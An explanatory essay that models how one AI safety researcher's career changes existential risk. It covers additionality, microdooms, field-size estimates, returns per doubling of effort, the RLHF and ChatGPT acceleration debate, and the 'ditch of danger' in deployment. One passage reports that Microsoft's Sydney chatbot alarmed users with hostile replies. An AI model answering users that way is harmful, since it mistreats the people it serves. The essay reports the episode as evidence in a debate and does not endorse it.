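# How to model an individual safety researcher's effect on AGI timing and on other risk-reduction work

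## What has to be counted when one person joins AI safety?

AI safety research aims to lower the chance of catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers study the internal workings of AI models, look for ways to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors, and try to break the safeguards on existing models before someone else does. Others work on policy, governance and advocacy. The field is still small, and people thinking of joining it want to know how much difference one more person makes.

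The effect of one person joining AI safety is harder to estimate than it looks, because it goes beyond the safety research they do. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a researcher can spend the next five years either in a safety field of 1,100 people or on preventing pandemics. Choosing safety could change the risk of a global catastrophe in three ways. Her research may make AI systems less dangerous. It may also speed up or slow down the development of more capable systems, and the date they arrive may affect how dangerous they are. Finally, pandemic prevention loses her work and any money that follows her into safety.

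An estimate that counts only a person's research leaves out much of what people in the field argue about. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to enter AI safety, acknowledges in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that some people think the field has done mostly harm so far, for example by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development.

### The basic terms

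Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* uses nearly the same definition, and gives advanced scientific research, product design and running a business as examples of such work.

Other people use the term "AGI" differently. OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, or be close, with the release of its model Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said that month that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* points out that some older definitions would put the arrival several years earlier, while by others today's systems still lack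 essential faculties. The dispute matters for the invented researcher because she can only hasten or postpone something that has not happened yet. Readers who think Astra already qualifies can take "the date of AGI" to mean the date of whichever later system they expect to bring the danger.

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. The second category includes disasters that people survive, such as a small group using advanced AI to seize lasting power. One person can change existential risk only very slightly. But the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that these catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have a very high expected value (the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability).

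A person's effect is the difference between what happens when she takes up safety research and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if she had not. The effect can be much smaller than a raw count. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time safety jobs. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with roughly 100 careers, on the assumption that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field. The 10% is a guess, but the same reasoning applies to any figure, because many of the graduates would have joined the field without the courses. We also cannot add such credits across people, because a teacher and a graduate may each truthfully say that a certain career would not have happened without them, and adding their credits would count that career twice.

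The marginal effect is the difference that one more researcher makes, as opposed to the average effect, which is the field's total effect divided by its size. If F(n) stands for the risk that n researchers remove between them, then

average effect = F(n) / n

marginal effect = F(n + 1) − F(n)

The average and marginal effects are equal when every researcher adds the same amount. If a field takes up its most promising projects first, F flattens as n grows and the marginal effect falls below the average. 80,000 Hours argues that an extra person can make a bigger difference in AI safety because so few people work on it, and mentions for comparison that the World Health Organisation alone employs over 8,000. That is a reason to expect a steep curve, but we can't tell from a headcount how steep it is. The average also misleads because a few researchers tend to produce far more than their colleagues,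 so the mean can be well above what a typical entrant achieves.

Additionality is the share of a person's work that nobody else would have done in the same job. It is one if the job would have stayed empty and zero if an equally good candidate would have taken it. The marginal effect is the effect of the field growing by one person. Additionality corrects for the chance that the newcomer instead takes a job that someone else wanted and could have done, which leaves the field the same size.

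### The accounting

With these terms the researcher's effect fits on one line:

**net effect = additionality × (direct effect − timing cost) − diversion cost**

Additionality is a fraction between zero and one. Every other quantity is an amount of existential risk, and a positive net effect means her decision to join makes the world safer.

The direct effect is the amount by which a researcher's safety work reduces AI risk, assuming AGI arrives on the same date whether or not she does the work. For example, if she finds a better way to detect deception in AI models and developers use it, the resulting fall in risk counts as part of the direct effect.

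The timing risk is the risk a researcher adds by changing when AGI arrives. It depends on whether she speeds up or delays AGI, and on whether an earlier AGI is more dangerous than a later one. If earlier is more dangerous and she speeds AGI up, the timing risk is positive. If she delays it instead, the timing risk is negative, and subtracting a negative number raises her net effect. Someone who believes that a delay would make matters worse has to count any delay she causes as harm, however good her safety work is.

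The diversion cost is the risk reduction lost when talent or money leaves other work for AI safety. For this researcher, it is mainly the pandemic prevention she would otherwise have done.

Additionality multiplies both the direct effect and the timing cost because both come from the same work. Suppose the safety employer had a second candidate just as good as she is. That candidate would have produced the same safety results and the same side effects on the pace of AI, so hiring her changes neither. Pandemic prevention still loses her, whoever else might have filled the safety job, so the diversion cost stays outside the bracket and is not multiplied by additionality. The employer she turned down may also find a replacement, so the diversion cost must count only the loss that remains after that.

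If a diversion cost includes money, it should count only the money that leaves other causes because the researcher joins. If a funder would have paid someone else to fill the safety post anyway, that money would have left other causes without her, so it should not be counted as part of her effect.

Some consequences follow from the algebra before anyone puts in a number. At an additionality of zero the net effect is simply minus the diversion cost, so a replaceable person with a valuable alternative does harm by switching, even if the safety post itself does a great deal of good. When the direct effect exceeds the timing cost, she comes out ahead only if

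additionality > diversion cost / (direct effect − timing cost)

If the bracket is worth twice the harm from diversion, her additionality must be above one half for her net effect to be positive. If the harm from timing exceeds the direct effect, the bracket is negative and a highly additional researcher does more damage than a replaceable one, so the usual advice to look for work that nobody else would do is reversed.

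One important simplification in the formula is that it applies the same additionality to her direct effect and to her effect on AGI timing. This assumes that her replacement would have handled capability-relevant findings as she does. He might have been just as good at safety research but much more willing to publish results that help developers build stronger systems. The difference she makes would then come from her caution rather than her safety results, so a fuller model would give each term its own fraction.

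### A unit for all the effects

The formula subtracts pandemic risk from AI risk, so both must be measured in the same unit. The microdoom works for both, unlike counts of papers published or vaccines developed. It is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe from any cause. A project that lowers the probability from 10% to 9.999% averts ten microdooms, whether it works on AI models or air filters.

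Some estimates used the same kind of quantity without calling it a microdoom. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced an online calculator for the probability that one person's joining the safety community averts an existential catastrophe. The post also suggests a rough threshold. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a large influence over the future. If a person's safety career has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, they can probably find a better use for their equal share of that influence. In the newer unit, the threshold is one ten-thousandth of a microdoom. This is a very low threshold, and the invented researcher can't tell from meeting it whether pandemic work would exceed it by more. The post says that the method could be adapted to communities working on other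 existential risks, which she would need for that comparison.

The unit's main advantage is that people can use it without first agreeing on how large the future is. Someone who cares only about the roughly 8 billion people alive today can treat a microdoom of extinction risk as 8,000 lives in expectation. Someone who expects 10^20 future people will put it at 10^14 lives, and someone who expects 10^40 will put it at 10^34. They can still agree that one career averts five times as many microdooms as another, which is enough to choose between those careers.

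Microdooms do not remove every disagreement of this sort. The unit measures total existential risk over all time, while most projects reduce risk during a particular period, and people disagree about how long the danger will last. Suppose two people agree that a project cuts the probability of catastrophe over the next decade by ten in a million. The first thinks the danger ends with that decade, so the project averts ten microdooms. The second expects nine more decades, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all nine is 0.9^9, or about 39%, so the project averts only 3.9 microdooms. In most cases where it prevents a catastrophe, another one happens later. If the second person expected 99 more decades at the same risk, the figure would be below a thousandth of a microdoom, and the two estimates would differ by a factor of more than ten thousand despite their agreement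 about the project's effect in the next decade.

This disagreement affects the absolute figures more than the comparison the researcher has to make. If her safety work and her pandemic work would both reduce risk in the same decade, she multiplies both effects by the same 39%, and the larger one stays larger. The disagreement affects her choice if the two kinds of work would reduce risk in different decades, or if one of them could shorten the dangerous period.

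A microdoom also leaves out some benefits. Pandemic prevention saves people from outbreaks that would never have threatened humanity as a whole, and safety research may prevent smaller AI accidents. Someone who values those benefits has to add them separately.

### How many people work in the field

The size of the field affects almost every part of the calculation. The average effect per researcher is the field's total effect divided by the number of researchers, and if returns diminish, a newcomer adds less the larger the field already is.

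The figure of 1,100 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and used team pages, LinkedIn and the organisations' research output to estimate the full-time equivalents at each (two people on half time count as one). His totals were about 600 in technical safety, at 67 active organisations, and 500 in non-technical work, at 49. For 2022 he had estimated 300 in technical safety and 100 in non-technical work.

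McAleese's count is probably too low. He describes the number for each organisation as an intuitive guess and concedes that he may have missed many people who work on safety part-time at the large AI companies. One commenter noticed that he had consistently revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher, between 1,650 and 2,200. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from a wider list of organisations and partly from a change of method, since he now assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded. 80,000 Hours also suspects an undercount, because the list covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. It puts the number of people focused on the most important risks from AGI at "a few thousand".

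The field has also had time to grow. At McAleese's fitted growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, a field of 1,100 people would reach nearly 1,400 by September 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, which run training programmes, expect around 2,000 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, though a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job.

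Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a newer count that covers only companies. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety full time, among more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimate was too low but did not supply a better one, and xAI did not respond. The figure can't be used to update McAleese's total because it leaves out universities, non-profit organisations and governments, and includes some work that he would probably have excluded, such as protecting users' mental health.

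The example of the invented researcher still assumes a field of 1,100 people, the only total backed by a published list of organisations. If the field is actually twice as large but achieves no more in total than people suppose, the average effect per person is half as big.

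## How much AI risk does one more safety researcher remove?

Nobody can run the world twice, once with a given researcher and once without her. People who estimate her direct effect therefore break it into quantities that are easier to guess. The online calculator behind *How much does work in AI safety help the world* was an early attempt. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, put it on its website, and the method came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher there. Users estimate three things:

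- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do before it arrives
- the size of the safety community by the time those systems exist
- the share of the remaining bad outcomes that a community twice as large would avert.

One reader replied that the tool had replaced one confusing question with two. According to the post, the answer is imprecise but should be right within a few orders of magnitude.

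### From a doubling to one person

To get from the effect of a doubling to the effect of one person, we need to know how returns change as a field grows. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, because we don't know how hard the problem is. Suppose making AI safe could take anywhere from 100 to a million researcher-years, and each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the amount needed. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 then adds as much chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. The value of an extra year of work is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will do before they need the solution.

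The formula below is a reconstruction from the three questions and this argument, and the tool's own code may differ in detail. Call the total risk P, the eventual size of the field N, and the share of bad outcomes that a doubling averts d. Then

risk removed by growing from N to n people = P × d × log₂(n / N)

risk removed by one more person = P × d × log₂((N + 1) / N) ≈ 1.44 × P × d / N

The factor of 1.44 is 1/ln 2. It is needed because the first newcomer in a doubling adds more than the last, so dividing the doubling's total effect by N would understate the first newcomer's effect. With a total risk of 25%, a 5% reduction per doubling and a field of 1,100, one more person averts about 16 microdooms. If the field grows to 5,000 before AGI arrives, the same person averts fewer than four. The tool therefore uses the field's eventual size, and entering today's headcount gives too high an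 answer if the field keeps growing.

### Three models that count in microdooms

Three short models on the Effective Altruism Forum estimate a researcher's effect directly in microdooms. All three assume that AI risk is above 20%, but they differ in how the field's effect depends on its size.

The logarithmic model starts with 350 people, close to the 400 that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives for 2022. It assumes that a field of an "ideal" 100,000 people would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. One more person then removes

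0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.0000496

or 49.6 microdooms, which the post gives as 49. The post describes the 20 points as the difference between a field of zero and a field of 100,000, but zero has no logarithm, and the published answer comes out only if the count starts at one person. If the 20 points were instead the gain still to come between 350 people and 100,000, the answer would be 101.

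For a field of 1,100, the same formula gives the invented researcher a direct effect of 0.2 × ln(1,101/1,100) / ln(100,000), or about 16 microdooms. The model includes headcount but not time, so the example treats her five years as one full place in the field. The result nearly matches the reconstructed tool's because the two use similar risk reductions per doubling of the field. This model spreads 20 percentage points over the 16.6 doublings between one person and 100,000, or 1.2 points per doubling, while the tool uses 5% of a 25% risk, or 1.25 points.

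Her effect depends far more on the field's current size than on its ideal size. Raising the ideal size a hundredfold, to 10 million, lowers her effect only from 16 microdooms to 11. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, an older estimate, put technical safety alone at 125 to 1,848 full-time equivalents, with 90% confidence. Her effect would be 138 microdooms at the low end of that range and 9 at the high end.

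The linear model is simpler. It spreads a risk reduction of 10 percentage points evenly over the growth from 350 people to 10,000, so each added person removes about 10 microdooms. Returns never diminish, so the five-thousandth recruit reduces risk as much as the first.

The skewed model divides the field's past risk reduction among its researchers. It assumes that 350 people have lowered existential risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. Researchers then avert 286 microdooms on average, but the median is 31 and the 90th percentile is 269, so more than nine in ten researchers fall below the mean. If we extend a curve through the published percentiles to the best researcher, that person accounts for about a third of the total reduction.

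The estimates of 286 and 49.6 microdooms differ because the first is an average effect per researcher and the second is a marginal effect, which is the relevant figure for a newcomer. The two models imply nearly the same total effect for the field. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people also remove about 10 percentage points of risk between them, or 291 microdooms each. Under logarithmic returns, the average effect is ln(N) times the marginal effect, which is about six times for a field of 350 and seven times for 1,100.

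### Average impact in Taylor's model

Jordan Taylor made the same substitution in 2022. His model was the only earlier attempt that Hazem could find for *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026). Taylor built a table with a column for each set of opinions, from those of sceptics about AI risk to those of people who expect AGI soon, and calculated the expected value of a safety career in each. He concluded that a safety career looks unimportant only to someone who is confident that the field will have plenty of staff, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

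Taylor estimated the impact per researcher by assuming that the safety community has a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise go wrong and safety work could matter, then dividing that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average effect, and that 500 researchers would have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000. They suggested assuming a relative risk reduction of 5 to 10% for each doubling of the field's cumulative effort, and expected the results to be similar but a bit smaller.

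Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. Users estimate how much a community half the size would achieve, and the spreadsheet fits a curve on which each additional researcher adds a little less than the one before. If half the community would achieve 70% of the result, the marginal researcher adds about 38% as much as the average researcher. This discount is smaller than the factor of seven under logarithmic returns, where the first few researchers account for a very large share of the total.

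Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve fits. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of making AI safe alone, while a whole organisation built around that person might succeed, so returns would rise before they fall. Taylor also defended using the mean researcher instead of the median. People don't know where in the distribution they will land before they enter the field, so the mean is the right expectation. After a year or two they know more, and those who turn out to be typical should revise the estimate downwards.

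### The 2026 calculator, input by input

Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between working in AI safety and starting a company and donating the profits. Using deliberately cautious inputs, he estimated that a short safety career was worth as much as donating $13.6 million to the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends for saving lives cheaply.

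Hazem's post uses a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its figure was 25%. That is the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no earlier catastrophe intervenes. Eleven forecasters gave answers between 3% and 91.5%, and the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Hazem could not remember where the 0.75% had come from, suspected that other numbers in the post were wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 0.75% is still within the range of published opinion. Hazem also cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range questions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. These figures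 are lower than 25% partly because extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover.

The working time is 3.6 years, from graduation in May 2029 until an assumed AGI date around 2033. Hazem dated the forecast behind that assumption to January 2026, but Samotsvety had made it three years earlier, and one of its members called it outdated. If AGI arrived before May 2029, he would have no working years and his estimated risk reduction would be zero.

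To adjust for productivity, Hazem counts each of a beginner's first two years as 0.3 of an average researcher's year and each of the next two as 0.7. His 3.6 years then equal about 1.7 average researcher-years, out of the roughly 15,000 he expects from the whole field. The 0.3 comes from Svein Kyvik's 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the more productive half of tenured staff wrote almost 85% of the publications. The other half wrote about 15%, or 0.3 of the mean each. Kyvik studied tenured academics, so Hazem is assuming that beginners resemble the less productive half. Publications are also spread much more evenly than impact is in the skewed microdoom model, where the median researcher achieves 11% of the mean. Two academics with the same number of papers may differ greatly in how much those papers matter, so Kyvik's figures can't be used to confirm or refute a split as extreme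 as 10% and 90%.

Hazem sets additionality at 30%, which he calls a judgement call. He supports it with figures from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, where applications grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. He takes this as a sign that newcomers are not fully replaceable, but it could equally mean that a growing number of applicants compete for each post, which would make each applicant easier to replace.

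The remaining inputs convert risk into a dollar value. Hazem estimates that about 90 billion people are at stake. He divides 3.3 billion births per generation by a 2% chance per generation of extinction from other causes, halves the result because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, and appears to add the people alive today. He estimates that saving a life through GiveWell's charities costs $4,000, or $5,400 after allowing for the chance that AGI soon makes the donation redundant.

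With his 5% risk reduction per doubling of cumulative effort, the calculation runs

0.0075 × 0.05 × log₂(1 + 1.72/15,000) × 0.30 = 0.0000000186

or 0.019 microdooms. Multiplied by 90 billion people, that is about 1,700 lives, worth $9.0 million at $5,400 each and $6.7 million at $4,000. The higher figure is two thirds of the stated $13.6 million and the lower one is half. The lower one is probably the right comparison, because Hazem's equivalent donation at mid-career, $18.4 million, exceeds $13.6 million by the same 35% by which $5,400 exceeds $4,000.

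Part of the gap may come from a different setting in the spreadsheet. In a reply to a commenter, Hazem mentions a reduction of 7% per doubling, which would raise $6.7 million to $9.4 million. He also reports that a 3% reduction lowers the donation he would have to match from $5.1 million a year to $1 million, though going from 5% to 3% should lower it only to about $3 million. The discrepancy is small next to the error in the risk figure. Replacing 0.75% with Samotsvety's 25% multiplies everything by 33, which gives 0.62 microdooms.

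### Where the thousandfold differences come from

The table below gives all the estimates in microdooms. The results that use Hazem's inputs already include his 30% additionality. The other models apply no such discount, which is equivalent to assuming 100% additionality.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed model, mean | 350 people have removed 10 points of risk | 286 |
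| Logarithmic model | field of 350 | 50 |
| Skewed model, median | 350 people have removed 10 points of risk | 31 |
| Logarithmic model | field of 1,100 | 16 |
| Linear model | 10 points between 350 and 10,000 people | 10 |
| Hazem's inputs, corrected | 25% risk, 5% per doubling | 0.62 |
| Hazem's inputs, as published | 0.75% risk, 5% per doubling | 0.019 |
| Hazem's inputs, most sceptical | 0.38% risk, 3% per doubling | 0.006 |

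The highest figure is about 15,000 times Hazem's published one. Counting only permanent catastrophes as existential would widen the gap further, because Hazem gives an AI catastrophe only a 50% chance of being permanent. But much of the spread disappears when the estimates describe the same person.

The invented researcher's 16 microdooms are about 850 times Hazem's 0.019. A factor of 32 comes from the risk removed by doubling the field, which is 1.2 percentage points in the logarithmic model and 0.0375 percentage points in his. Another factor of about 8 comes from each person's share of the field's work, since she is one of 1,100 people and he supplies 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years. The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from his additionality.

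The factor of 32 comes almost entirely from different estimates of the size of the risk. If total AI risk is 25%, the logarithmic model's 1.2 percentage points per doubling are a relative reduction of 4.8%, practically the same as Hazem's 5%. Two people can therefore agree on the proportion of the risk that safety research removes and still differ by a factor of about 30 on the value of a career in it, if one thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely and the other thinks it is quite likely.

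The factor of 8 has more to do with time. Hazem divides by all the work the field will do before AGI, including future years, and he expects to work for less time than the hypothetical researcher and to be less productive. If she works five years at average productivity out of the field's total of 15,000 researcher-years, and each doubling of that total removes 5% of a 25% risk, her direct effect is 6 microdooms before additionality. The example keeps the figure of 16 microdooms, but that assumes the field stays at 1,100 people. If AI systems do much of the safety research before AGI, the total will grow even faster and one person's share will shrink.

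### Evidence on returns per doubling

No one has measured how much risk a doubling of safety research removes. The 5% in Hazem's calculator, which he says is the input he trusts least, comes from the commenter on Taylor's model, who offered 5 to 10% without data. The 20 points in the logarithmic model are an assumption, and users of the Global Priorities Project's tool supply their own figure. The close match between 4.8% and 5% is therefore only an agreement between two guesses.

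We can at least check what the guesses imply about the past. Growing from one person to 1,100 takes about ten doublings. If each doubling had removed 5% of the remaining risk, the field would already have eliminated 40% of the original risk, or 65% at 10% per doubling. Many people would find that hard to believe of a field this young. The commenter proposed the rule only "over some range", and it may not hold for the earliest doublings. Cotton-Barratt warns that his models depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption and that a different rate of decline could change their conclusions substantially.

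Returns could also be negative, even with the date of AGI held fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream safety research, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is having any positive effect. He argued that worthless research uses up attention and that exaggerated results encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, worried that experiments on current models crowd out work on the much more capable systems that would pose the greatest danger. In reply, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that a doubling lowers AI risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, so a modest chance of harm lowers the estimate only a little. It would fall to zero only if harm were as likely as benefit, or much larger.

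*The impact you might have working on AI safety* avoids the doubling question by comparing the date when somebody builds AGI with the date when somebody works out how to make it safe. In this model, humanity dies if AGI comes first and is unsafe by default. A researcher brings the solution forward, and the chance that she saves the world is the chance that AGI arrives between the new solution date and the original one. Users estimate what share of all safety progress comes from her organisation, and how much she speeds up its progress compared with the slightly worse researcher who would otherwise have had her job.

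If the invented researcher speeds up all safety research by 1/1,100 for five years, the solution arrives 1.7 days earlier. With a 5% chance that it would otherwise have come less than a year too late, and a 20% chance that AGI is deadly without it, she averts about 45 microdooms. Both percentages are invented, and the speed-up is again an average researcher's share, so the marginal effect would be smaller. The post calls its assumptions very strong and wrong. In this model, safety is either solved or unsolved, and progress towards AGI never helps solve it. The model's advantage is that readers can see what the answer depends on. A researcher matters most if the solution would arrive at about the same time as AGI, and hardly at all if it is certain to arrive decades before or after.

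### Whether early work counts for more

Under logarithmic returns, a year of work is worth the same whenever it happens, because its value depends on the total the field reaches by the deadline. But commenters on the Global Priorities Project's tool pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, which favors early work because a large workforce at the end can't make up for a late start. The reply was that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten.

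Cotton-Barratt's own argument is that if AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of them matters more. In 2015 he compared work aimed at AGI within two decades with work aimed at the five decades after that, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median view was that early AGI was 0.22 times as likely as late AGI, that present-day work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early AGI because researchers could better foresee what would help, and that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, which makes work aimed at early AGI about three times as valuable. The individual estimates varied enough to reverse the conclusion. His early period runs until 2035, and anyone who now thinks AGI is more likely before that date than after it should put the first ratio above one,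 which strengthens the case.

Early researchers may also attract later ones. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field grows in proportion to the work it has already received, so that 1% more work today means 1% more at every later date. A person's effect then depends on her share of the work done so far, rather than her share of the eventual total. If the field has done 5,000 researcher-years to date (an invented figure) and will have done 15,000 by the time AGI arrives, the invented researcher's share triples, and her effect rises from 6 microdooms to 18. The extra 12 come from people she draws into the field, and they count only if those people would otherwise have stayed away. Cotton-Barratt considers unlimited proportional growth unrealistic and expects the truth to lie between his two models.

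Early work also has a drawback, because researchers who start long before AGI know less about the systems they are trying to make safe. Cotton-Barratt calls this nearsightedness. A project abstract from the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on risks from technology, proposed measuring it by checking how well people had predicted what would help against earlier challenges. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending faster. That favours starting soon, but unlike a researcher's time, money can be saved for a better project.

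## How can safety work speed up or slow down AI?

The direct effect is calculated with the date of AGI held fixed, but a safety researcher can change that date without trying to build a more capable system. Her methods may improve AI products, or reassure a company enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Her ideas may spread to people who build AI, and she may later work for them. She can also slow AI down, mostly by giving other people reasons for caution.

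### Safety methods that improve products

Debates about how safety work affects the pace of AI often start with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers helped develop and that OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it knowledgeable but not helpful. If someone types a question, it may carry on with more questions. In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers from the model, many times over, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then answers many new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

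Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, for safety reasons. He expected people would one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they could not easily check, and thought researchers should first get the simple version working, in which people judge things they understand. A team under Geoffrey Irving applied the method to language models in 2018 and 2019, and others at OpenAI later built it into products. Christiano left in early 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users two months later.

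In early 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had brought AGI nearer. He argued that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good example answers, worked nearly as well. The more important RLHF became, he argued, the more likely it was that some company would have developed it without him. He attributed ChatGPT's success to the chat window, the free access and the public's failure to notice how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

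A commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either had no effect, good or bad, because others would have developed it anyway, or made him partly responsible for the consequences of ChatGPT. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or in a different way. His team worked on RLHF before it was profitable, which gave safety researchers a head start on harder problems, while companies would have adopted it anyway once it became profitable. In terms of the accounting formula, he was claiming higher additionality for the safety benefit than for the acceleration, so a single fraction can't describe his case. He also conceded that the head start was less valuable than he had hoped, because the harder methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, and researchers could have waited for those models.

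In the best-known reply, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI across the whole industry, including Google's internal spending. He attributed at least half of that, or $5 billion or more, to RLHF. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other leading lab to set up its own version of RLHF between the two releases.

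Habryka later checked the $10 billion figure against a rough estimate of total AI investment. He guessed that the world would invest $200 to $500 billion in AI in 2023, that this amount could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on how well particular products did. Product performance would then account for $50 to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that.

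Christiano at first called the estimate unreasonable. He argued that if every important event in AI received credit on this scale, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained. He then realized that he should have added the variances of independent causes, not the sizes of their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²). Once he understood that Habryka meant 2 to 5% of a very broad total, he said he could probably agree. By the end, the two were arguing over how many weeks ChatGPT had brought AGI forward.

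Christiano and Habryka did not settle how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. OpenAI had sold access to two similar models, one trained mainly by imitation and the other with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which RLHF gave a real but modest improvement. However, the two models may have differed in other ways, and a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, alarmed users with hostile replies. Observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took Sydney as evidence that chatbots trained that way were not good enough to sell. Others blamed careless training, since Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because it is only one chatbot and its training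 history is uncertain.

Christiano's claim that others would have done the work rested partly on John Schulman. Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* introduces him as having led the creation of ChatGPT and co-authored PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so he had the skills. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Better evidence would be a company with no ties to the safety community that had started on RLHF independently before ChatGPT, but neither man named one.

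RLHF added an unusual amount of value to a product, but Christiano expects most practical safety work to have some commercial value. Companies hesitate to deploy AI that fails on unusual inputs or confidently states falsehoods, so research on robustness or honesty helps them sell it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that making a product more valuable is different from improving its general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning. Some safety research even reduces capabilities. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberately misleading pictures makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Hendrycks also could not name a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, though another commenter cited a 2022 model design as an example of interpretability inspiring better systems.

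Hendrycks's distinction is useful for choosing projects, but it leaves out the revenue that safety work can bring in. Suppose the hypothetical researcher finds a better way to detect deception in AI models. This would not make the models more capable, but a bank might buy a system it would not have trusted before, and the developer could spend the income on building a larger one. Hendrycks accepts that safety work can speed up AI in this way but considers the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly.

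### Making a dangerous system acceptable to release

Safety work can also lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. David Krueger, in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls this the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, one that does not do what people want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and at that stage the incentive to deploy it is very strong. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes the same stage as a dangerous valley and attributes it to externalities, because the developer takes the profit while most of the possible damage falls on other people.

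The argument needs four premises:

1. Developers hold a system back while they can see that it is unsafe.
2. Safety research fixes some of the problems they can see.
3. Developers accept more risk than is good for the world, or underestimate the risk that remains.
4. The research does not make a release safe enough to compensate for the greater chance of one.

The third premise can hold even if developers are careful. They may judge the danger to themselves correctly but give too little weight to everyone else, including future generations. They may also become overconfident if earlier fixes have prevented the smaller accidents that would have warned them.

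The fourth premise can determine whether safety research raises or lowers the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 20% chance of releasing a system, and a release has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is 10%. Safety research then fixes the visible faults, and the chance of release rises to 60%. If the chance of catastrophe after a release falls only to 40%, the total risk rises to 24%. If it falls to 10%, the total risk drops to 6%. If it falls to about 17%, the total risk stays at 10%.

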